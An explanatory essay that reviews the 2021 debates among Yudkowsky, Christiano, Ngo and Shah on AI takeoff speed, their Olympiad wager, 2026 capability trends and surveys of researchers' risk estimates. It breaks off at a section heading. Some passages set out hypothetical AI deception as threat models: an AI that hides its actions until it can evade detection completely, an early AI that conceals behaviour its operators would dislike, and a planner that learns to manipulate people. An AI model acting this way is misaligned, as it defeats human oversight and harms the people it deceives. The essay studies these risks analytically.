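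Yudkowsky's central example was the chimpanzee, which has most of a human's brain machinery but far less than a tenth of a human's effect on the world. Christiano's essay explains this gap by arguing that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers try to make every system useful, so usefulness should rise steadily. Yudkowsky accepted that the two processes differ but thought the example still showed something about minds in general. He argued that evolution adds only a few genes at a time, and that a few genes added to something like a chimpanzee produced a creature that could master a great many new domains at once. Some small changes therefore bring wide generality, and AI developers may come across one.

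He gave several reasons why a small technical change might have a sudden effect. The first is feedback, which he illustrated with a nuclear pile. If each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, almost none are left after 10,000 generations. At 1.001, there are about 22,000 times as many as at the start. The comparison is loose because the neutrons don't change the rate at which they multiply, whereas an AI that improves itself would change its rate of improvement. Christiano accepts that there will be a feedback loop but disputes how quickly AI would pass through the range near the threshold.

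An AI's behavior could also change suddenly for strategic reasons, even if its ability to hide its actions grew smoothly. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would expect to get caught, so it would do nothing suspicious until it could hide everything. Its operators would see no partial attack before the full one.

Yudkowsky also expected regulation to keep AI's effects from showing up in economic statistics. He said that designing a vaccine already took about a day and the rest of the delay was bureaucratic, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. He thought regulation would also limit AI's effects in housing, aviation and medicine. He expected the trend in world output to break only once an AI was strong enough to bypass governments, and he thought the trend would no longer matter by then.

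On 4 November he compared AI investors to someone who wanted the fastest possible animal. For most of human history, intelligence didn't help us outrun cheetahs, so such an investor would have kept improving cheetahs and ignored humans until very late. AI investors might likewise pay for whatever is profitable now and neglect the line of work that leads to AGI. Christiano replied that he was interested instead in when AI could replace the people who design better robots, and that he expected AI systems that were mediocre researchers to be "spectacularly valuable" years before great ones existed. Yudkowsky thought an AI that replaced those designers sounded like a sign that the world was about to end or already had.

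### What it would change for alignment

In Christiano's view, developers would spend some years with systems that caused real damage but could not yet overpower anyone. They could see which safeguards failed and replace them. Governments could cite the damage as a reason to act. In a hard takeoff, safeguards would have to work on a kind of system that nobody had studied.

Yudkowsky doubted that warnings would help much even if they came. He imagined an early AI that partly understands its situation and avoids behavior its operators would notice and dislike. Most operators would be pleased with it. The few who recognized the danger might stop, but they would not know how to fix the problem, and somebody else would carry on. He also thought the response to COVID showed that even a large, visible threat does little to move governments toward the policies recommended by people who study it.

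Christiano told Yudkowsky that the basic reason to worry about alignment was almost independent of takeoff speed, though a fast takeoff would make advance preparation more valuable. One reader of their exchange found a gradual takeoff more frightening in some ways, because anyone planning a pivotal act has to guess what the world will look like when the time comes, and in a gradual takeoff the world might have changed several times by then.

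A soft takeoff therefore helps only if the weaker systems fail in ways that resemble the later danger and people have enough time to do the research. Yudkowsky denies that the failures will resemble it, and a series of doublings that is over in two years might not leave enough time.

### Biological anchors, and a point from Shulman

In a 2020 draft report, Cotra had already tried to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of the time, using quantities from biology as reference points, or *anchors*. One anchor was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. A much larger one was the computation performed by all nervous systems during evolution. She divided her probability among these and other anchors, then estimated when someone could afford that much computation. Her median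 at the time was about 2050.

Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in a fictional dialogue. He argued that machines and brains use computation so differently that the amount a brain needs is almost no guide to the amount an AI will need. He pointed to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had used a similar comparison in the 1980s and arrived at a date of about 2010. Karnofsky replied that he used the anchors only to put rough bounds on the date.

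This dispute was about when AGI will arrive, but it rests on the same disagreement as the dispute about takeoff. If progress comes mainly from larger training runs, as Christiano thought, a date calculated from the price of computing is informative, but if AGI depends on one missing idea, the calculation gives only the date when people could afford to use that idea.

Shulman's remark to Ngo about errors in long chains of reasoning suggests how steady improvement could look abrupt. If errors are independent, each tenfold fall in the error rate lets a system complete tasks about ten times as long. A system could therefore go from finishing a paragraph to finishing a project in a few years without gaining any new kind of ability. His point partly supports both sides, since the cause is gradual but the effect on people's jobs might be abrupt.

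### The search for a bet

Yudkowsky said repeatedly that AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 had surprised people who reasoned as Christiano did. Christiano answered that they had not surprised him much, and that anyone who claimed credit for past events should be willing to predict some future ones. He offered to bet on any subject Yudkowsky chose in AI, science or technology.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a bet. Yudkowsky expected life to stay more or less normal until the world abruptly began to end, while Christiano expected smooth growth to end it smoothly, so both would extrapolate the same trends for the next few years. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky disagreed, but he could win a bet on this only when the world ended.

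Christiano and Yudkowsky also discussed Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, which had just come out. Christiano suggested that its value would climb quickly to some starting point below $10 million a year and then roughly double each year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to feel very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. Christiano's range of expectations was narrower, and they disagreed about how to give credit when forecasts differ in this way, which was partly a dispute over forecasting style. Christiano wanted a little credit each time something unremarkable happened, while Yudkowsky wanted him to state his narrow forecasts in advance.

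An apparent test came up by chance on 3 November. A new program, EfficientZero, had learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, and its paper compared it with MuZero, which DeepMind had trained on 200 million. Yudkowsky wrote that, if the comparison held, the result would be "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" as applied to current AI. Another writer then estimated that the best version of MuZero would need only about four times as many frames as EfficientZero to do as well. Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought gains of about fourfold and twofold, so another fourfold gain was unremarkable. DeepMind also turned out to have a similar result of its own and had not cared much about this measure. Yudkowsky agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was standard and credited Christiano with "a Bayes point".

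### The Olympiad wager

Christiano and Yudkowsky finally settled on forecasting whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students attempt six very hard problems over two days. A gold medal usually takes five correct solutions, though in some years four are enough. Christiano first put the chance of an AI winning gold in 2024 at about 1%. Yudkowsky thought a public forecast of 8% by 2025 was too low and said "at least 16%" by the end of that year. Christiano raised his own figure after looking at old problems and medal thresholds.

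Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* set out the final terms in February 2022. The AI had to exist before the contest it was tested on and work under the contest's time limits. Success at any one contest from 2022 to 2025 would count.

| Claim | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| An AI achieves a gold medal score | Below 8% | Above 16% |
| An AI solves the hardest problem | Below 4% | No figure |
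| An AI achieves bronze or silver | Perhaps 20%, a rough guess | No figure |

The two men bet what Christiano called epistemic credit (how much weight other people should give their views) rather than money. Cotra helped shape the terms by suggesting that he make clear how much more a gold would impress him than a bronze.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google both announced gold medal scores. The prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was to resolve to yes if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. A later comment under Christiano's post reports that the market resolved to yes with his confirmation. Some traders had been confused about the deadline because both men had at first talked about the end of 2025. Christiano explained on the market's page that his 8% was for the stricter condition that the AI exist before the contest.

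An observer who thought Yudkowsky and Christiano equally reliable in 2022 should now favor Yudkowsky's model. Yudkowsky gave an AI winning gold a probability of 16% and Christiano gave it 8%, so the win favors Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, and the observer should trust his model with a probability of about 67%. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92 to 84 in Christiano's favor, and the observer's trust in Christiano's model would have risen only to about 52%. Christiano described this as one bit of credit for Yudkowsky if an AI won gold and an eighth of a bit for himself if none did. He also invited Yudkowsky to raise his probability and earn more credit. At 32%, the ratio would have been 4 to 1, and the observer would have ended up trusting Yudkowsky's model with a probability of 80%.

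Even 67% is probably too high. A reader objected under the post that neither man had spent much time on the question, so a good or bad guess about mathematics contests was little evidence about the rest of their views. Christiano mostly agreed and moved his advice about weights into a footnote. He also listed reasons why the result would be only weak evidence about takeoff. Few people had invested in automated theorem proving, there was hardly any trend to extrapolate, and the field had little economic importance, so a jump there was compatible with his view of crowded industries.

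Still, he had said beforehand that a gold might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. He would change his mind somewhat less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems. The 2025 results were close to this second case, since both systems solved five problems and missed the sixth, which was the hardest under his rule.

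Yudkowsky had not expected a gold medal either, as he gave it only a 16% chance. Someone who had said 50% in 2022 would have been more accurate than both men. The clearest lesson of the wager is that AI improved at mathematics faster than either had thought likely.

### Their other forecasts

Yudkowsky's view of AI investment has held up less well. In September 2021 Christiano guessed that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and he expected the total to reach something like trillions before AI transformed the world. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, because he thought regulation would block the profits needed to support such investment. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, up from $410 billion (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta,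 and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Much of that goes to buildings and chips rather than research, and revenues are nowhere near trillions, so Christiano's scenario has not fully arrived, but investment has moved a long way in the direction he predicted.

He was wrong about Nvidia. He expected competitors to reduce the company's markup on AI chips and its shares to fall behind those of other firms exposed to AI. *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (Fortune, August 2026) reports that its sales doubled in a year. Revenue doesn't measure markup, but that growth is hard to reconcile with competitors catching up. The result doesn't count in Yudkowsky's favor, because he had declined to make a prediction of his own.

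The Codex forecast was probably too low. Doubling each year from $10 million in 2022 would give $160 million in 2026. No published figure covers that product line alone, but OpenAI's total annualized revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026). Demand for the company's models as a whole therefore more than tripled in a year, without the kind of overnight jump that would have counted against Christiano's view.

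Yudkowsky's doubt that transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, would learn expert engineering reasoning from text is harder to score. He added that a change of architecture would void a bet on it. The systems that do such work in 2026 have not learned from text alone, and their makers publish little about their design, so a strict judge would call the bet void. But most readers would use the forecast as a guide to what GPT-3's descendants could do, and it would have badly misled them.

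### What the 2026 measurements show

METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (2025). The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 (about 3.6-fold growth a year), but every 89 days since 2024 (about 17-fold). METR corrected its method in March and cut some recent values by up to 20%. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a slower doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter measure that requires the model to succeed 80% of the time.

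The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it found that the best score had risen about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The pace has hardly changed since. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year.

Progress on a single test can look far more abrupt than this. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle environments that people can solve without instructions. The best score was about 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. By September it was 62.7% under the standard set-up, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Progress looks discontinuous on that test alone, but Epoch's index over the same months is close to a straight line.

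Readers of the 2021 exchange had argued about the same problem with GPT-3. One showed that GPT-3's score on a standard test of text prediction was only a year or two ahead of the trend. Another replied that nobody had used that trend to predict what the model could do, such as learning a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Both were right, and both points apply to the newer results. An average can improve smoothly while the particular abilities people care about appear at times nobody predicted, and the ability to escape control could be one of them.

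The steady index, the investment and the long series of useful products count in Christiano's favor. Anthropic also said in September 2026 that the share of its AI research led by its model Claude had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August, though its own models made the ratings. That looks like the gradual automation Christiano predicted. But world output has not accelerated as his test requires, and so far it has done what Yudkowsky predicted. The acceleration of 2024 also shows that a trend can change without much notice.

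Yudkowsky can fit all of this into his view, since he said in 2021 that there might be plenty of smooth trend lines underneath the end of the world. But he did not predict these particular lines, so they do little to support him. The speed of progress is a stronger argument for his view. A horizon of 16 hours has to double about seven times to reach 2,000 hours, roughly a person's working year. That would take about 3.7 years at the long-run rate since 2019, 2.4 years at the Security Institute's rate, and 1.7 years at METR's rate since 2024. These are extrapolations, and the trend may slow. If it holds, developers will have only a few generations of models to learn from, and they will face much of the problem Yudkowsky describes even without a sudden jump in capabilities.

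Growth in world output would separate the two views most clearly. Yudkowsky agreed that 10% growth in one year, plainly caused by AI, would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario. Evidence against Christiano's view could come sooner. He said a big application of AI that came from a clever insight in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view. He would therefore have to revise it if a small team with a new design overtook the large laboratories on a wide range of valuable work.

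The pace of AI research is probably the most useful thing to watch, because both men thought it would be decisive. Christiano expected the whole field to speed up in step as AI takes over more of the work, with each doubling somewhat shorter than the last. Yudkowsky thought AI might do a large share of the routine work for years with modest effect, until one change in design produced a leap within weeks. Researchers may have trouble telling these apart with current tests. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and one model had already reached that length. A steady rise and a sudden jump beyond that point could therefore look much the same on its chart.

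## What counts as evidence for an abstract argument

After the 2021 conversations, Ngo thought that he and Yudkowsky had been held back by their different attitudes toward high-level abstractions such as consequentialism, which Yudkowsky applies to chess programs, cats and future AI. Yudkowsky complained in Ngo and Yudkowsky that typical members of the effective altruism movement had no experience of using a deep generalization to get right answers in cases it didn't obviously cover. He thought they therefore heard his arguments as slogans, like blaming capitalism for everything wrong with the world.

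### Predictions made in advance

Ngo's doubts began with Yudkowsky's older idea of *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI improves its own design and the improved AI then makes further improvements. Ngo thought Yudkowsky's early writing had relied on this idea too heavily, since deep learning went on to produce powerful systems without it. He suspected that consequentialism might also matter less in practice than in theory.

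Yudkowsky admitted that he had failed to foresee how much progress would come from using thousands of chips, but he denied that this counted against the idea. He compared his mistake to that of a company that worries about how its app will cope with a million users, then fails because it can't hire enough programmers to build it. The company's ideas about handling a million users may still have been sound. Ngo replied that a correct argument about the wrong subject becomes incorrect if it relies on the unstated assumption that nothing else will matter more. Yudkowsky accepted this, but said he had already allowed for such surprises by repeatedly warning about unexpected "miracles".

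Ngo therefore wanted some sign that consequentialism was a precise concept and not just an evocative metaphor. A full explanation would have been the best sign, but Yudkowsky found that hard to give, so Ngo asked what advance predictions the concept had yielded. In comments that *Shah and Yudkowsky* reproduces, he compared his position to hearing the financier George Soros say that an event confirms his theory of reflexivity, which holds that investors' beliefs and market prices shape each other. The listener can't judge the claim if the theory is too loosely defined to yield reliable predictions. Ngo saw his request as similar to asking for a bet, which also helps to separate real predictions from explanations made up afterward.

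One exchange between Ngo and Yudkowsky shows why Ngo was worried. Ngo pointed out that people often don't see their moral instincts, such as the instinct not to kill, as a way of reaching any outcome. Yudkowsky answered that this was "a defect of human reflectivity about their consequentialist structure", meaning that people steer toward outcomes without noticing it. Yudkowsky may be right, but if his concept of consequentialism covers both people who think about consequences and people who refuse to, it is hard to say what would count as evidence against it.

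Yudkowsky thought Ngo was applying the wrong standard. A theory like Newton's gravity, which led astronomers to Neptune, should make successful predictions, but people use probability theory and calculus to organize what they know and don't trust them because of such discoveries. He imagined a critic who never asks Newton how he knows that the planets fit his equations, and instead wants calculus to produce a valuable object first, as alchemy had. He thought the right question was how anyone knows that a real thing is close to the abstraction. When Ngo asked whether successful predictions in economics supported expected utility theory, the mathematical account of coherent choice, Yudkowsky said that the Apollo space program was much deeper evidence. Humans succeeded at space travel even though evolution had not selected them for it, or for nuclear engineering, and he took this to show that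 the pattern behind effective planning is simple enough to work almost anywhere.

Ngo agreed about calculus, but said that its use in mechanics is so clearly defined that this kind of confusion can hardly arise. He placed evolutionary theory between calculus and gravity because it is partly a new abstraction and partly a new fact about the world, and people easily misapply it to subjects such as cultural change. Evolutionary theory also looks like the better comparison for consequentialism. The mathematics of coherent choice may be beyond dispute, but the claim that the first AI able to do decisive work will resemble that mathematics closely enough to be lethal is a factual one.

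Expected utility theory can make predictions of the kind Ngo wanted. One reader used it to derive some about how bacteria balance their needs for energy, amino acids and membrane lipids, and called them advance predictions because he had seen no experiments that tested them. If experiments confirmed them, they would support the theory as an account of living things but provide little evidence about AI.

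Yudkowsky offered few predictions about AI itself. In Ngo and Yudkowsky, Ngo asked whether he had predicted, between about 2008 and 2015, what AI would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky couldn't think of any such predictions and said that his model doesn't produce them except in "a rare flash of predictability". A later dialogue, *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, defends theories that can't give dates. A character called the Epistemologist suspects that Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated is a fraud but can't say whether it will collapse within two years. The company's Spokesperson, who promises to repay everyone with a profit by then, calls this theory unfalsifiable. Readers can see that the Epistemologist has the better theory. But investors in a real fraud can also ask where the payouts come from, and nobody can yet inspect an advanced AI's goals so directly.

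Yudkowsky also told Ngo that he had specific ideas about how to build AGI, but that revealing them would harm the world if they were true, and an argument based on them would be unsound if they were false. He tried to get around this by arguing that people can sometimes tell in advance which way learning more would shift their views. For example, he thought that anyone who learned how the first AGI uses computation would give up on biological anchors like Cotra's.

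Ngo replied that learning more had moved him the other way. He had once thought the rapid rise of humans was a fairly good reason to expect a rapid rise of AI, but he found it less convincing after looking into the role of culture. Yudkowsky pointed out that AIs have advantages that brains lack, such as that people can run more of them. Ngo had come to doubt this as well, because in 2021 it was difficult to improve a trained network by giving it more computation while it ran. Yudkowsky expected that this difficulty would lead someone to invent better designs. He was right about that ability, since *reasoning models*, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, do perform better when they spend more computation on a question. But Yudkowsky admitted at the time that he didn't know how to turn his general point into an argument about the specific thing Ngo cared about.

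### Concrete plans

On 6 November 2021 Yudkowsky told Shah that optimistic plans stay abstract because they look much worse as soon as anyone fills in the details. His example was "an AGI that just helps humans", which an optimist may credit with the good points of two different systems. When asked how powerful it is, the optimist may briefly imagine it handing over recipes for protein factories that build nanotechnology, and answer that it is powerful enough to save the world. When asked how safe it is, the optimist may instead imagine it giving a mathematician a hint about a proof, and answer that it is very safe.

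Yudkowsky said that he talks about nanotechnology in such detail to keep the argument concrete. If an AI sends megabytes of instructions to tiny manipulators that put trillions of atoms in place, it is obviously powerful, but it is also obvious that no human could check what all the instructions do. He thought that the habit of testing general statements on particular cases was dying out. The physicist Richard Feynman had used it when he heard a class discuss "essential objects" and asked whether a brick was one. Everyone in the room turned out to have a different idea of what that would mean.

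In the same conversation he made a stronger claim, which readers quoted in the March 2022 question session. He said that any consistent and reasonable account of the underlying mechanisms will lead to a less optimistic forecast than "freely combining surface desiderata", that is, picking the features one would like an AI to have. Vaniver, a forum user who defended this principle, had once refused to believe Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proves that no method of ranking three or more options by vote can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Vaniver accepted the theorem only after having to write out a complete voting rule.

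Shah told Yudkowsky that he didn't understand why the claim would be true of *any* consistent story. In the later discussion on MIRI's series, he accepted the abstract point but thought it proved very little. Someone who freely combined the most hopeful features would put the chance of catastrophe at about zero. Shah's own estimate was already far above that, and showing that the risk is more than zero doesn't show that doom is nearly certain. He also said he wasn't picking features freely but trying to predict what an AI would be like from what its training selects for. Vaniver answered that a single unchecked assumption can make a plan that is sure to fail look 95% safe. That is possible, but it gives no reason to think Shah's plans contain such an assumption.

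When Shah complained that stories of doom were vague too, Yudkowsky offered one about a successor to MuZero. It got better at planning by playing video games, and it learned a lot about people, whom he called "the Things That Generate Text", from hundreds of terabytes of web text. It learned that some of its tasks involved people and began planning how to influence them, much as it had once learned to deal with the enemies in Super Mario Brothers.

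Shah doubted that the AI would start manipulating people as quickly as Yudkowsky expected, but he thought it would eventually. He thought this could end in catastrophe if the early signs of manipulation didn't worry the programmers. Yudkowsky supposed that they would be worried but, as with other warning signs, unable to fix the cause. The details therefore made it clear how the AI would start to manipulate people, but did much less to show that nobody could correct it.

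In March 2022 Soares asked Ngo, Christiano and Shah for an equally detailed story in which things go well. Shah offered a document he had written a couple of years earlier, and warned that parts of it were out of date. One reader objected that its tools for inspecting an AI might reveal a plan to kill everyone without giving anyone a lasting way to remove that plan. Shah agreed that the document did not address this. This is the kind of gap Yudkowsky expected, but one example from an old document is weak evidence for a general rule about optimism.

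### Mainlines and probability distributions

Vaniver opened the session by asking why Yudkowsky's statements seemed to come from one connected picture of the world, while other people's often seemed merely "not absurd". Shah replied that when he says something might happen, he means it happens in some of the futures he gives real probability to.

Soares used whole numbers to illustrate how he thought reasoning about abstract properties could go wrong. Nobody can picture every whole number, so people think about properties such as "even" and "odd" instead. Someone might then lose track of which properties are compatible and claim to be imagining a number that is both. Pointing out that 14 is even and 7 is odd doesn't support the claim, because only a single number with both properties would. In the same way, someone may think it possible that an AI is strong enough to end the danger, and also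 possible that an AI is weak enough to be safe, without having in mind any AI that is both. Soares said that almost nobody visibly tries to describe one complete hopeful scenario.

A mainline, a specific story of how events might unfold, can be used to check whether an argument's assumptions are consistent. In a comment, John Wentworth compared this to building a mathematical model, where finding one system that meets all the conditions, even an unlikely one, shows that they don't contradict each other. Vaniver made a similar point about startups, whose founders benefit from a plan in which everything works even if they think events almost certainly won't follow it exactly.

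Christiano said he draws many possible worlds at random and starts again when he notices that one is inconsistent. He thought Yudkowsky differed from him by believing in strong regularities that hold in all of these worlds. Vaniver's example of a regularity was that the number of apples sold equals the number bought, which is much easier to predict than the price. If part of a hopeful story breaks a regularity that Yudkowsky believes in, Yudkowsky finds that part obviously improbable. Someone who doesn't believe in the regularity sees one more unlikely detail in a story that was already unlikely because it was detailed. Christiano therefore didn't think that asking people for their mainlines would resolve such disputes.

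Shah found the insistence on a mainline so odd that he suspected he had misunderstood it. He thought an ideal reasoner keeps many hypotheses and adjusts their weights, and that someone who talks about only one will do worse. He has a mainline for whether rain will wet the sidewalk, but saw no reason to expect one for something as complicated as the future of AI. He does work out some scenarios in detail and look for contradictions. He agreed that Wentworth's check was useful, and said he had given a fairly concrete answer every time Yudkowsky asked for one.

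The discussion then became more mathematical. Shah said that when he needs the probability that several things are all true, he estimates each one and multiplies, as if they were independent. Vaniver objected that this makes impossible combinations look possible. Shah answered that it can also make likely combinations look unlikely:

| Properties of a whole number | Estimate from multiplying | Correct share of numbers |
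|---|---|---|
| Even, and odd | 1/2 × 1/2 = 25% | 0% |
| Even, and divisible by 4 | 1/2 × 1/4 = 12.5% | 25% |

Vaniver and Shah both found real cases. Vaniver cited an analysis of lab-grown meat, in which some hopes for the industry required much bigger bioreactors and others required much smaller ones. Shah cited OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota. People had expected it to need planning at several levels, teamwork, an understanding of causes and other abilities, and thought it very unlikely that one algorithm would have them all. A fairly standard learning method was enough.

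Shah agreed that the error becomes one-sided when people search through many plans. If ten independent plans each have a 10% chance of working, the probability that at least one works is about 65%. But if all ten depend on the same uncertain fact, the probability is still 10%. Shah denied that he reasons this way.

Vaniver thought that Yudkowsky's critics had trouble describing a specific future in which things go well. Ngo replied that other people can seem this way either because they know less than you or because you are overconfident. He added that when Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to forecast the next decade of machine learning, Yudkowsky seemed to be the one who had trouble being specific. Vaniver thought this was different because Yudkowsky often said that he had no special knowledge in those cases. Even so, Ngo was right that a picture is not more accurate just because it is more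 detailed and connected.

### What evidence about AI could settle

The argument about combining features depends partly on whether usefulness and safety tend to go together in the same AI system. Shah's method will be too pessimistic if they do, as the abilities did in OpenAI Five, and too optimistic if they conflict, like the requirements for the bioreactors. Testing whether skill and acceptance of correction improve together from one model to the next would help answer this question.

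Evidence is harder to apply to consequentialism, as Ngo found when he tried to design an experiment. He suggested giving people at the 10th percentile of intelligence an economics textbook to study for a month, then asking them and GPT-3 what inflation is and what happens to it when the government prints money. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 hadn't learned from textbooks, and that a fair test would have people read a thousand Reddit arguments and try to write convincing ones. Ngo then imagined a later model that could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky said it could do this by paraphrasing arguments it had read, without any ability to do science. He also had little trust in peer review, and found a news story about three MIT students who had fooled scientific journals. Ngo said this position wasn't unreasonable, but made it harder to find tests on which they disagreed.

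Yudkowsky suspected that systems trained by gradient descent without much general intelligence would be worse at science than a "village idiot", which Ngo called a strong prediction. By 2026, successors to GPT-3-style models had devised training methods that beat those of human researchers on known alignment failures. This counts against Yudkowsky if those systems still lack much general intelligence, but not if they have acquired it. Researchers have no agreed way to measure this, so the result can't settle his disagreement with Ngo.

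Yudkowsky is willing to change his mind about some things. On 19 October 2021, in *Yudkowsky and Christiano*, he called one AI result "an iota of evidence for Paul over Eliezer". But results like that one, or the Olympiad bet, are mainly about how fast AI progresses, and his argument about what a sufficiently strong planner would do hardly depends on them.

A more direct test of Ngo's question would have several people who say they understand consequentialism look at new AI systems and predict, without consulting each other, which ones will resist correction. If they agreed with one another and did better than people who don't use the concept, Ngo would have good reason to call it precise. The test would work on systems that are safe to study, and Yudkowsky wouldn't have to reveal how he thinks AGI will work.

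### Ngo's suggestion

In remarks that Vaniver quoted at the start of the session, Ngo said he didn't find Yudkowsky's core intuitions about intelligence too implausible, but didn't think they were compelling enough to support so much of the argument. He expected further debate to run into the same differences over abstractions. He thought it would be more productive to try to inhabit Yudkowsky's worldview "deeply enough to rederive his conclusions", and then to find new explanations that led to clearer cruxes.

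Soares's comparison of a plan to a laser helped Shah and others discuss why corrigibility might conflict with planning. Asking several people to start from Yudkowsky's premises and work separately could also show how precise his ideas are. If they kept reaching different conclusions, the premises would look more like a metaphor. People who spend months learning to see the world his way may also pick up his confidence, so it would help if some of them tried to find where the argument fails.

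Vaniver wanted more people to develop this skill, and worried that they were leaving it to Yudkowsky to find the flaws in their proposals. Shah rejected that description. He said he tries to break his own proposals, disagrees with Yudkowsky about what is wrong with them, and usually doesn't ask him because he doesn't expect the answer to be useful. He expected the same was true of Christiano and Ngo.

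## How large researchers think the risk is, and where it comes from

About a dozen people took part in the 2021 conversations, too few to show whether the rest of the field was as divided. Three surveys give a better idea. In May 2021 Bensinger asked researchers how large the risk from AI was. Nine months earlier, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett had asked a partly overlapping group which kind of catastrophe they thought most likely. Severin Field later asked a wider population, mostly AI researchers who don't work on alignment, about the beliefs that made them worried or unworried.

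Researchers often call their estimate *p(doom)*. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) defines this as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Some people use "existential catastrophe" to mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society, so two people can give the same number for different events.

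### Bensinger's two questions

Bensinger asked how likely it was that the future would be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical safety research. A second question was how likely the same outcome was because AI systems had not done what their deployers intended.

His notes in *Existential risk from AI survey results* explain "enough" research by telling respondents to compare our future with that of a world that makes a huge effort on safety. For example, ten thousand top researchers, running as simulated minds on fast computers, might work on the problem for what feels to them like 200 years before anyone builds AGI. Someone who thinks AI would probably go wrong even then should give a lower answer to the first question than to the second.

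He sent the survey directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts shared it at OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute, Open Philanthropy and the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. He received 44 replies, a response rate of about 38%. The median answers were 20% to the first question and 30% to the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

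Individuals were much further apart than these averages suggest. One respondent answered 1.9% and 2%, and another answered 98% and 96%. The first put the chance that humans would achieve AGI at around 94%, but disagreed with the second about what would happen afterwards. Many respondents also said that their figures were uncertain or might change if they thought about the question for longer.

Estimates varied partly by employer. On the second question, the five respondents who said they worked at MIRI had a mean of 80% and a median of 70%, while those who named any other employer had a mean of 28% and a median of 26%. Without the five from MIRI, the mean for the whole survey would fall from 40% to about 35%. Seventeen people named no employer, and some of them may have worked at MIRI too.

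The published figures are less informative about technical and strategy researchers. Among respondents from the five organizations in Bensinger's earlier forecast, 10 of the 15 technical researchers gave more than 10% on the first question. Only one of the other four, who worked on strategy, did. One more such answer would have raised the strategy researchers' share from a quarter to half, so this is hardly evidence that they are less worried.

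The comments are more informative about why people's two answers differed. One person gave 20% and 90% because they thought technical research was necessary but only a small part of what the world needed to do. Another gave 26% and 66%, saying that the company building the AI might ignore a good solution, that anyone who used it might lose out to competitors, or that there might be no solution. A third gave 10% for the first question and only 5% for the second, because such an enormous research effort might also prevent disasters caused by failures of coordination, such as a nuclear war.

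### The people who did not answer

The 73 people who didn't reply to Bensinger could have moved his median a long way in either direction. If all 117 people had answered, the median would be the 59th answer in order of size. If at least 59 of the 73 had put the risk below 10%, the median would be below 10%, whatever the other 58 people said. Likewise, if at least 59 had put it above 50%, the median would be above 50%.

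Neither extreme is likely, since the people who didn't reply worked at the same places as those who did and presumably disagreed with each other too. But nobody knows what they thought, and the median of 30% covers only the 44 people who answered. Bensinger checked whether his own colleagues had been especially keen to answer. They made up about 15% of the people he asked and 19% of the respondents who named an employer, a small difference. This comparison can't show whether worried people at the other organizations were keener to answer than their colleagues.

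Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had a better response rate, with 75 replies from 135 people, or 56%, but the missing answers could still change the median a lot. If all 60 people who didn't answer would have given lower figures than everyone who did, the median of the full group would be the eighth lowest of the 75 answers.

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts took steps to reduce this problem in a much larger survey. It wrote to around 20,000 people who had published at leading AI venues and received 2,778 responses, about 15%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people wouldn't decide whether to take part based on their views about extinction. The group also paid respondents and sent many reminders. Bensinger's respondents, by contrast, could all see that his survey was called "Existential risk from AI".

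About 95% of the people who answered at least one of AI Impacts' questions reached the end. The group calculated that even if everyone who left early or skipped the later extinction question had been among the least worried, the medians would still be 5%. That calculation doesn't account for the 85% who never took part, and a similar one that included them would be even less reassuring than it is for Bensinger's survey.

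AI Impacts provided a more useful check by looking separately at respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Their median for human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power was also 5%. People who have hardly considered a subject are unlikely to fill in a long survey to make a point about it, so campaigners probably didn't produce the 5%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some AI researchers were concerned the results were biased toward alarm, and noted that AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and other organizations that promote effective altruism. The check partly addresses the worry about who took part, but it can't show whether the questions themselves led people toward higher figures.

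### How the wording changes the number

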